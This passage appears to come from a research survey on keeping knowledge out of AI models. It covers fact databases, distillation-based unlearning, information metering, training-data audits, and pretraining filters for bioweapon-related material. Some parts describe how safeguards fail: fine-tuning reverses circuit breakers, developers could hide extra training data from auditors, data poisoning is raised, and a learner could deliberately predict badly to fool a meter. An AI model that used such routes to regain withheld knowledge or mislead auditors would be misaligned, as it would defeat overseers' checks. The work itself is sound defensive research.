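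With the database on, these models are remarkably accurate for their size. Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on hard questions, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. However, the test was designed to measure what models know unaided, and Co-LMLM could look up facts while Claude could not. On tests of general language understanding, both kinds of model did about as well as ordinary ones.

The last column matters more for limiting knowledge, and it is less encouraging. Without the database, Co-LMLM still completed a third of the statements. It could presumably guess some of these from the wording, as when a sentence gives a man's nationality and leaves his profession blank. But Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge stays in the weights. The model still trains in the usual way on any fact the marking process misses.

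Deleting an entry from the database is much easier than removing a fact from a model's weights. Both groups tested deletion on a benchmark of 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for some of these authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about them from those of a model that had never learned about them, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. Invented authors are an easy case, though, because nothing else in the training text mentions them.

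Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and removed names from the training text. Software replaced each person, place or organisation with a label such as PERSON184, using the same label for a name throughout a document. Their largest model, with about three billion weights, then answered 3.8% of a set of factual questions from memory, compared with 40.3% for a matching model trained on the original text. When the relevant passage was in the context, it scored 49.8% and the matching model scored 46.8%.

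The procedure makes much of the drop to 3.8% inevitable, because Cohen and colleagues replace the names in the questions too, and a model can't recall where PERSON184 was born. The score is therefore little evidence of what else is in the weights. The software also missed 10–13% of names, and the researchers deliberately left numbers and dates in place. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training questions, so the results with context don't show how the models would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

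Even so, removing names serves Drexler's aim of keeping from a learner the particulars it would need to plan about the outside world. But the learner can still get the names from its context or a search tool. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model of 400 million weights that learned to search the web during its initial training. On average it answered more questions correctly than a model of three billion weights without search, and its training used about 6,700 times less computation. Moving facts out of the weights may therefore leave a system just as well informed.

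### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and head of AI at Tesla, wants to separate learning ability from knowledge for reasons that have little to do with safety. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed removing some of a model's knowledge and keeping what he calls the cognitive core. Global Advisors' *Quote* reproduces his description of it as "this intelligent entity that is stripped from knowledge" but still contains problem-solving algorithms and strategies. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him elsewhere describing a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026* reports a lower estimate of about one billion weights, with an external memory for facts.

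This resembles a distilled learner but is much less strict. A billion weights at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, enough to hold an enormous amount of contingent knowledge. A model that solves problems written in English must also have kept at least its knowledge of English.

The best support for the idea so far comes from mathematics. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model trained on only 40 billion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words), where developers often use trillions. It did well on two benchmarks of mathematical problems and kept some ability on a test of general knowledge. Its developers suggest combining such a model with a separate store of facts, but they have not built the combined system. One would expect the separation to work best in mathematics, since so much of it can be derived, so these results don't show how well a small core would reason about medicine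 or politics.

### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Karpathy's proposal requires a way to remove knowledge from a model. Ordinary unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a copy of an unlearned model would retain less of the hidden knowledge. They made the copy by knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher".

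They first trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, intending to remove its knowledge of Korean afterward. They also trained an ideal model of the same size on the English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a network with random weights, to imitate the ideal model until their outputs were almost identical to its own. Judging by their outputs, neither student now knew more Korean than the ideal model.

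When the models were briefly trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the ideal model, which had never seen Korean before. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in what their weights contain, so testing a model's answers is not enough to show that it lacks a piece of knowledge.

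Developers seldom have an ideal model to copy, so in a second experiment Lee and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to the original model and copied each result into a fresh network. The copies relearned much more slowly than the models they came from, and some came close to matching a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Resistance to relearning also depended on the quality of the model being copied. In arithmetic, the worst of the three methods produced a model with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the wanted ones, and its copy was less resistant.

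Training a whole network afresh is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They mix its weights θ with random noise N,

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

and train the result to imitate the undamaged version. When α is 0 the weights stay as they were, and when α and β are both 1 nothing of them is left. More damage gave better protection but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and people had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

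The method did less well in a more realistic trial, which used an existing model of about two billion weights and material related to biological and cyber weapons. It again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88%. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, since they used text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

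The random starting point matters, and this result is useful for Drexler's purposes. A fresh network learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that those outputs don't convey, though they may convey more than people can see in them. It does learn everything else the teacher demonstrates, so the method removes a chosen subject without producing a learner that is generally ignorant. Relearning also remains possible, and a much more capable system might even work out multiplication from addition without lessons.

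### Whether reasoning depends on broad knowledge

Korean is easy to do without if one only needs English. Removing knowledge is harder when other abilities depend on it, and there is some evidence that this is common in language models. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes an attempt to cut a general model down to a single skill, such as programming. The researchers looked for the neurons (the network's basic units) that contributed least to that skill and deleted them. But the skills overlapped and were spread across the whole network, so pruning for programming also damaged the abstract reasoning that programming relied on. Training on a narrow subject from the start could not replace the foundational skills that come from broad training either.

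The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that a cognitive core may be hard to build because a model may need stored examples of a technique in order to use it. Removing the examples would then remove the technique too. He also cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that larger models form better abstractions. When asked about dogs, a small model activates only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also activates patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs abstractions like these, and they fit only in a large network, a small core will reason badly however well its developers choose its training data.

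Neither argument is conclusive. The difficulty of removing a skill from a finished network doesn't show that a network trained differently would be as entangled. The models with external databases are a small-scale counterexample, since they lost many facts but understood language as well as before. Goedecke presents his points as possibilities. But the experiments that support separation used models of at most a few billion weights, and mostly tested them on reading comprehension and simple common sense. They haven't shown that a model can reason about difficult practical questions after losing most of its facts.

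These projects have also removed only certain kinds of fact. A model trained on text without names still reads that PERSON12 went to hospital with a fever and that the doctor prescribed antibiotics. From many such sentences, it can learn what hospitals, doctors and antibiotics are for. Much of this is contingent knowledge too, but it is spread through the meanings of ordinary words, so no software can mark it and move it to a database. Marking the facts that were removed required a model that already knew a great deal, GPT-4o in one project and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the next.

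## Measuring how much information a learner has taken in

In his account of knowledge metering, Drexler leaves open how to measure the information a learner receives. The natural unit is the bit, but an auditor can count bits in several ways, which can give very different totals for the same training run.

### From the size of the data to the size of the lesson

The simplest measuring tool is a compression program. If C is the program and D is the training data, the length |C(D)| of the compressed file, plus the fixed length of the program that unpacks it, is an upper limit on the information in D. Ten copies of a document compress to little more than the size of one, as they should, because the extra copies add almost no information.

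However, compressed size doesn't depend on the learner. A file of a million random digits can't shrink below about 415 kilobytes, while a physics textbook of the same length usually compresses further. By this measure, the digits would therefore contain more information than the textbook. Material the learner already had would also count in full.

*Prequential coding* measures data by how well the learner predicts them, one item at a time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe how it works for a neural network. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained copies. Before each item, the network assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and the sender encodes the actual item in log₂(1/p) bits. Both then train their copies on that item in exactly the same way and move on. The total length is

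L = Σᵢ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is the i-th item and Pᵢ is the network as it stood just before training on it.

Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses, all heads, and the learner estimates the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The first toss takes one bit to encode, the hundredth takes 0.014 bits, and the whole sequence takes about 10 bits. If the coin is fair and lands heads 500 times, the sequence takes about 1,005 bits.

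Most of those 1,005 bits are noise, and the learner can't use them to predict the next toss. To estimate what it did take in, one subtracts the cost of the same data under the finished model P_M:

information absorbed ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

This gives about 8.5 bits for the run of heads and 5 for the fair coin, although the fair coin's sequence took a hundred times as many bits to send. Developers usually plot a network's prediction error during training. The estimate is the area between that curve and its final level, so anyone with the training log can calculate it.

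Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic because it subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result may not be an upper limit itself. They also use a stricter method, *requential coding*, in which a student network trains on text that a teacher network generates. Encoding each piece of text takes roughly as many bits as the two networks' predictions differ by. This method is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The heuristic estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods ranked the datasets in their experiments similarly.

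A prequential meter could also help check whether a distilled learner contains as little knowledge as it should. If a learner that hasn't yet been trained on the first pages of a French course predicts them well, it must already contain some French. This check assumes the learner isn't deliberately predicting badly.

### Information in the weights

One can also start from the finished model and ask how much it helps to describe its training data. In symbols, this is

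I(X; Θ̂) = H(X) − H(X | Θ̂),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the data in bits and H(X | Θ̂) is the uncertainty that remains once the trained model Θ̂ is available. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that this quantity mixes two things. A model that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised the number or may be able to multiply.

They separate the two with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the subject. For a single item x, the memorised information is

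log₂ 1/p_ref(x) − log₂ 1/max(p_ref(x), p_model(x)).

Suppose the item is a seven-digit telephone number. The reference model can do no better than chance, so it assigns the number a probability of one in ten million, or 23.3 bits. If the trained model assigns it a probability of one half, or one bit, it has memorised 22.3 bits. If the item is instead the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a reference model that can multiply predicts it as well as the trained model does, so the measured memorisation is zero.

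To measure how much a network can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits (11 per token). As the dataset grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

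In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter. They measured factual knowledge, such as a person's birthplace, that a model can produce when asked. Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in the length of the data, whether or not the model could use the information to answer a question. Their standard is looser, so their larger number is not surprising. The two groups also used different data and estimation methods, so the gap between their estimates doesn't measure how much of a model's memory is unusable.

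The number of bits stored per parameter varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the same general approach with random labels and its own family of small networks, and reports about 0.8 bits per parameter rather than 3.6. All these figures measure what training achieved, and a better training method might store more.

For a model with a billion weights, the higher figure gives

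1,000,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 450,000,000 bytes, or 450 megabytes.

This is enough to hold almost 4,800 copies of the 94-kilobyte list of 20,000 English words. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the capacity would be 100 megabytes. Both capacities are far too large to serve as a safety limit by themselves, since a short set of dangerous instructions would fit many thousands of times over.

A model's limited capacity means it can't keep most of what it reads word for word. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model has room for about one bit per 520 tokens. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more data than that, they stored less about particular passages and predicted new text better. A measure that counted only memorised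 bits would have fallen while the models were becoming more capable.

### Limiting what one record can contribute

*Differential privacy*, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a limit on the influence of each training record. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and a training procedure A that involves some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

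Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105, so someone who examines the weights learns very little about whether the record was included. With ε = 10, the factor can be as high as about 22,000, which is a very weak limit. Practical versions usually allow a small probability that the bound fails. Developers typically enforce the limit by capping how far each record can move the weights in a training step and then adding random noise.

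The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same information. If k records differ, the bound becomes e^(kε), so for a fact that appears in 100 documents, the bound is e^10 when ε = 0.1 for each document. This is intentional, because a medical model should learn that smoking causes cancer without revealing whether a particular patient smoked.

Differential privacy is suited to keeping out a secret that appears in one document. It does little to keep out a subject that many documents discuss, and most subjects that developers would want to withhold are of this kind. Treating a whole collection of documents as one record would extend the protection to the collection, but training would then need much more noise, and the model would learn less about everything else.

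### Information that takes computation to extract

AlphaZero's knowledge is hard to account for by measuring its inputs. Its designers gave it only the rules of each game, yet its trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play. In algorithmic information theory, this information isn't new, because the shortest description of a program's output can't be much longer than the shortest descriptions of the program and its input combined. But the theory assumes unlimited computing power, which would let anyone work out AlphaZero's weights from the rules and the training program.

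Finzi and colleagues define a measure for learners with limited computing power, which they call *epiplexity*. They start from the minimum description length sum but admit only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. The epiplexity of the data is the length |P*| of the winning program. It measures the structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract. The second term, for the same program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, or the part that looks random to such a learner.

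A pseudorandom number generator, for example, expands a short seed into a long string of digits. Someone with unlimited computing power could find the seed, so the string contains little information by the standard measure. A learner that can't find the seed has to treat almost every digit as random, so for that learner the string has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers gave language models a random starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. They made no progress on rule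 30. Rule 54 produces partly predictable patterns, and the models kept improving as training continued, so the epiplexity was high. The models learned very different amounts from the three sets of data, although the programs that generated them were almost the same length.

The order of the data also affects how much structure a model extracts. One version of a large collection of chess games gave the moves before the final position, so the model could predict the position easily by following the moves. The other version gave the position first, so the model had to work out how the game might have led there. It made worse predictions with this version but extracted more structure. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

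A figure for the information in a curriculum is incomplete unless it states how much computation the learner can use. Epiplexity typically grows with available computation, so a strong learner may get more from the same lessons than a weak one. An auditor who measures a curriculum with a smaller model than the one that will be trained on it could dismiss as noise something the larger model can learn. Finzi and colleagues found that higher epiplexity tends to go with better performance on new kinds of data, but they caution that it doesn't indicate whether the structure a model learns is relevant to any given task.

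### A large gain from 26 bytes

A very small amount of information can also make a large difference to what a model can do. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights and trained it on school-level word problems in mathematics. They left the original weights W as they were and added an adjustment:

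W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the original weights and represent their strongest directions, while each P is a fixed random matrix. Training sets only the numbers v, which many parts of the network share. With 13 numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

Training 13 numbers raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Both results used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward when its final answer is right. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, 13 numbers gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. They suggest that imitation requires a model to absorb the wording of the solutions along with the method. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, but that bit concerns only whether the final answer is right. With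 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, the rewards came to at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

The 15-point gain depends partly on the test set-up. In another set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before training and 91.8% with the 13 numbers. However, its average over six mathematical benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from adjusting all the weights.

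A course in arithmetic could not fit into 26 bytes, so Morris and colleagues think the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this by applying the method to other models. With four trained numbers, a Qwen model gained 6.9 points on a set of harder problems under the same kind of reinforcement learning. Models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points with four numbers or fewer. If the small update itself contained the skill, we would expect it to help all of them. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems.

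The 26 bytes therefore measure only the difference between two models. An auditor who approved updates by size would approve this one, even though it changed what people could get the model to do. Conversely, a model could memorise 450 megabytes of random digits and be no better at anything except reciting them. Both examples consider only the amount of information added, and an auditor who also knows what a model already contains can judge an update much better. This is a reason to meter from the beginning, as Drexler proposes, instead of starting with a model whose earlier training nobody recorded. Still, the experiments cover only mathematics, and updates this small may do less in other fields.

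### Checking which data a developer used

An auditor can learn little about content from a number of bits, so they also need to know which documents the learner received. Developers who meter their own system can keep a log, but a regulator or a foreign government may not trust it, and little can be learned about the documents from the finished model. A common test classifies a passage as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. In the 2025 study of memorisation, Morris and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The test scored 96% when the training set was small, but only 55% when the training set reached about seven tokens per weight. Guessing would score 50%. Present-day language models train on at least a hundred tokens per weight.

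In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, proposed checking the training process instead. They use the term *Proof-of-Training-Data* for any protocol by which a developer can convince an auditor that particular data produced a particular model. In their version, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data in order, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor then proceeds roughly as follows:

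1. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of every document and combine the hashes into a single number. This number must generate both the random starting weights and the order of the data in the transcript.
3. Take about 1% of the documents from each stretch between two checkpoints, and test whether the model had memorised them by the end of that stretch.
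4. Look for sudden jumps in the model's error or in the distance the weights moved.
5. Repeat the training for any suspicious stretches and a few random ones, and compare the resulting weights with those in the transcript.

The second step prevents a developer from inventing a false history for an existing model. Without it, the developer could choose starting weights close to the finished ones, or design data that push the weights in the desired direction. Changing one character in one document changes the hash, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't adjust the data to fit.

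The third step relies on a regularity that Choi and colleagues observed in language models. A model usually shows the strongest memory of a document at the first checkpoint after training on it, and the memory then fades. They measure memorisation of a document d as

M(d, W) = average error on documents held out of training − error on d,

where W is the checkpoint. If a developer claims to have used documents that the model never saw, the expected peak is missing.

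The researchers tried the tests on a model with 124 million weights and on published models with up to one billion. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate training runs, checkpoints that no training had produced, and stretches of training from which the researchers had secretly left out some of the data. Apart from the repeated training in the last step, checking takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

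When the aim is to limit knowledge, the main danger is that a developer cheats by training on extra data. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Extra data also move the weights further than expected, and Choi and colleagues detected this effect when they added 5% of computer code to a stretch of ordinary web text. But each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was about 25 million. A forbidden textbook of 200,000 tokens would make up only 0.04%, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't catch small additions.

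The protocol also requires the developer to fix the dataset before training begins. This rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts during training, so the protocol could not have verified the training behind the 26-byte update. The auditor needs access to confidential data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues do not prove that the tests will withstand new attacks. They suggest, for example, that a developer might disguise the effect of extra data by using a lower learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights) than it reported.

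## Choosing what a learner is shown during training

An audit can establish which documents a developer used, but somebody first has to decide what a model should learn from. Drexler wanted developers to start with nothing and add material they had checked. Companies that train language models start with a vast collection, much of it from the web, and remove what they don't want. The most important difference is that a document nobody has classified is left out under Drexler's approach but kept under the companies' approach.

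### Curricula and filters

Drexler's distilled learner starts with almost no knowledge, so the audited curriculum used to turn it into a specialist is a nearly complete record of what it has been taught. Developers can therefore be fairly sure that it hasn't been taught politics, for example, even though they can't interpret its weights. Drexler also suggests distilling the specialist again after training to remove anything it learned but doesn't need for its tasks.

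A document that nobody has classified is left out of a curriculum but passes through a filter. If a curriculum lacks something useful, the specialist model performs badly at some task, and its users will probably notice. But the model learns any dangerous material that a filter misses, and this may go unnoticed until someone asks the right question. A developer who worries mainly about dangerous knowledge therefore has good reason to prefer a curriculum.

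Choosing all of a model's training data by hand is difficult because there is so much of it. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words. A training set of 550 billion tokens holds roughly 400 billion words, which would take that person more than 13,000 years. Software would have to approve most of a curriculum this large, so the developer would again depend on a classifier, although it could still reject whatever it was unsure about. Siddiqui and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance every ability a general model should have. They note that hand-picked data are common in the later stages of training, where a small amount is enough. Choosing data for Drexler's specialist systems would be easier than for a general model, because a system such as a theorem prover does not need training data on most subjects.

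### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built a filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They wanted to protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, so the safeguard had to survive further training.

The researchers first defined the topic using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to test harmless knowledge related to biological threats. This let them study the problem without handling dangerous information. A language model then extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the same subjects to make a blocklist.

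The next step was a search for these terms, which took little compute. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that led the project, reports a blocklist of about 6,000 terms and a total of over 400 million documents. About 92% of the documents in the main collection contained too few of the terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training set.

A small language model could then examine the rest. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish, for example, steps for creating a pathogen from advice to cover one's cough. Screening the data took less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

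O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used in the last stage of training. The weak version did the same to the main collection but used the classifier on the smaller one, removing only 4.96% of it. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on a normal amount of science.

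They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models went through slightly more than one pass of their data to reach the same total as an unfiltered model. Finally, they tested all the models on the unwanted subject and on general knowledge.

### What the errors add up to

A filter can leave in an unwanted document (a false negative) or take out a harmless one (a false positive). *Recall* is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* at 98% recall and 44% precision.

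Suppose that a filter with these figures screens 400 million documents, 1% of which are on the unwanted topic. It catches 98% of the 4 million unwanted documents, or 3.92 million, and misses 80,000. Only 44% of the documents it removes are unwanted, so it removes 3.92 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 8.91 million in all, including about 4.99 million harmless ones. The false-negative rate is 2%, and the false-positive rate, out of 396 million harmless documents, is 4.99 ÷ 396 ≈ 1.26%. The second column below applies the same two rates to a topic that is ten times rarer.

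| | Topic is 1% of documents | Topic is 0.1% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 4,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Caught | 3,920,000 | 392,000 |
| Missed | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,990,000 | 5,035,000 |
| Precision | 44% | 7% |

With the rarer topic, the filter removes about 13 harmless documents for every unwanted one. The five million documents lost are a small share of the 400 million, but they would come mostly from neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary microbiology, where the filter is most likely to make mistakes. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 80,000 missed documents but also remove more harmless ones.

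The missed documents matter more if the model needs only a few of them to learn the subject. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a fixed false-negative rate becomes less safe as training sets get larger.

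### Further training and open-book questions

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than chance on WMDP-Bio when the questions came without answer choices. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability.

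O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material the filter had removed by fine-tuning them (training the finished models further) on the documents associated with WMDP-Bio. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. The safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

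The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 can run a few thousand more. They think finding good teaching material would be harder. The WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous documents may be even harder to collect. But the protection then depends on the documents being scarce, and someone who already has them may not need the model to learn them.

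A model may not need to be trained on the filtered facts to use them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the summary was in the context. They could still read and reason about biology in general, so they could use facts they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from answering even when the context contained the answer. However, none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with open-book questions.

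These experiments cover one subject and use models not trained to follow instructions. They test knowledge with short questions, and answering those takes much less knowledge than making a weapon. Within those limits, they are strong evidence that knowledge a model never acquired is harder to bring out than knowledge it has learned to withhold.

### Anthropic's experiment and current practice

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared several classifiers, including one that used a "canary" model trained on harmful documents. If the canary predicted a new document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably contained similar material.

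Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some by answering harmful and harmless questions. Sonnet, following written rules, was also the best classifier, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the small model, either alone or with a second check by Sonnet.

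The second check made the filter useless. Models trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about the harmful subjects than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which Sonnet had done well. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out what the filter does.

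With the small classifier alone, accuracy on questions about the harmful subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing, and two-thirds remained. Performance on harmless tests did not drop significantly. The effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because that project removed whole areas of related biology while Anthropic's classifier looked for text that was itself harmful. A model can learn the answers to many test questions from documents that no one would call harmful.

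Many companies filter training data for safety, but their filters may be quite crude. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that most leading developers do "basic" filtering, and cite documents from 2024 and 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the company's safeguards in 2026 mainly as refusal training and classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. It mentions Anthropic's filtering study as earlier research. As the 33% figure illustrates, readers can infer little about how much knowledge remains in a model from a company's statement that it filters its data.

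### Filtering parts of documents

A document on a harmless subject can contain a dangerous paragraph, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep both or remove both. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its developers trained it on English documents, but it unintentionally learned some basic French from snippets in some of them.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. To label tokens, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of patterns, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 patterns related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated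 at least one. Labelling the whole training set this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a token to tell, for example, whether "virus" refers to a disease or to computer security.

The researchers tried two ways of using the marks. In the first, the model still reads the marked tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces the tokens in the text, which removes more information but leaves gaps in the sentences.

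They measured the effect by working out how much training on unfiltered data would give the same prediction error on medical text. With the second method, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered out, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but its knowledge of biology suffered only slightly. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria when asked to explain them.

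When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a few extra errors made an accurate filter much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove far more text, since this removes nearly all the medicine but leaves enough of everything else for a large model to learn from. However, the model then performed worse in every subject.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. This seems to conflict with the worry about larger training sets, but both could be true at different scales. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get through the filter, or from examples in its context. Their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the trend may not continue.

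### Confining a topic to removable weights

Labelling every document correctly is not the only way to deal with errors. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed another in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment that training makes to a weight by a number that depends on the current example:

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ(x) · ∂loss(x)/∂θⱼ,

where θⱼ is a weight, η sets the size of the step, and the derivative shows how the error on example x changes with that weight. If mⱼ(x) is 0, the example can't change the weight. If it is 1, training proceeds as usual. A developer can thus reserve a few weights for an unwanted subject, let documents on that subject change only those weights, and set them to zero at the end.

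Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which handles three groups of documents differently:

| Document | While the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights are set to zero | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | All |

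The rule in the third row makes the method tolerant of mistakes. The model learns early on to use the reserved weights for the unwanted subject. When it later meets an unlabelled document on that subject, its error depends strongly on those weights, so most of the new learning goes there too. This differs from a curriculum, which keeps unlabelled documents out, and from an ordinary filter, which lets them in without restriction. Shilov and colleagues measured the adjustments and confirmed that unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than the other weights.

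They tested the method by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the other weights fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

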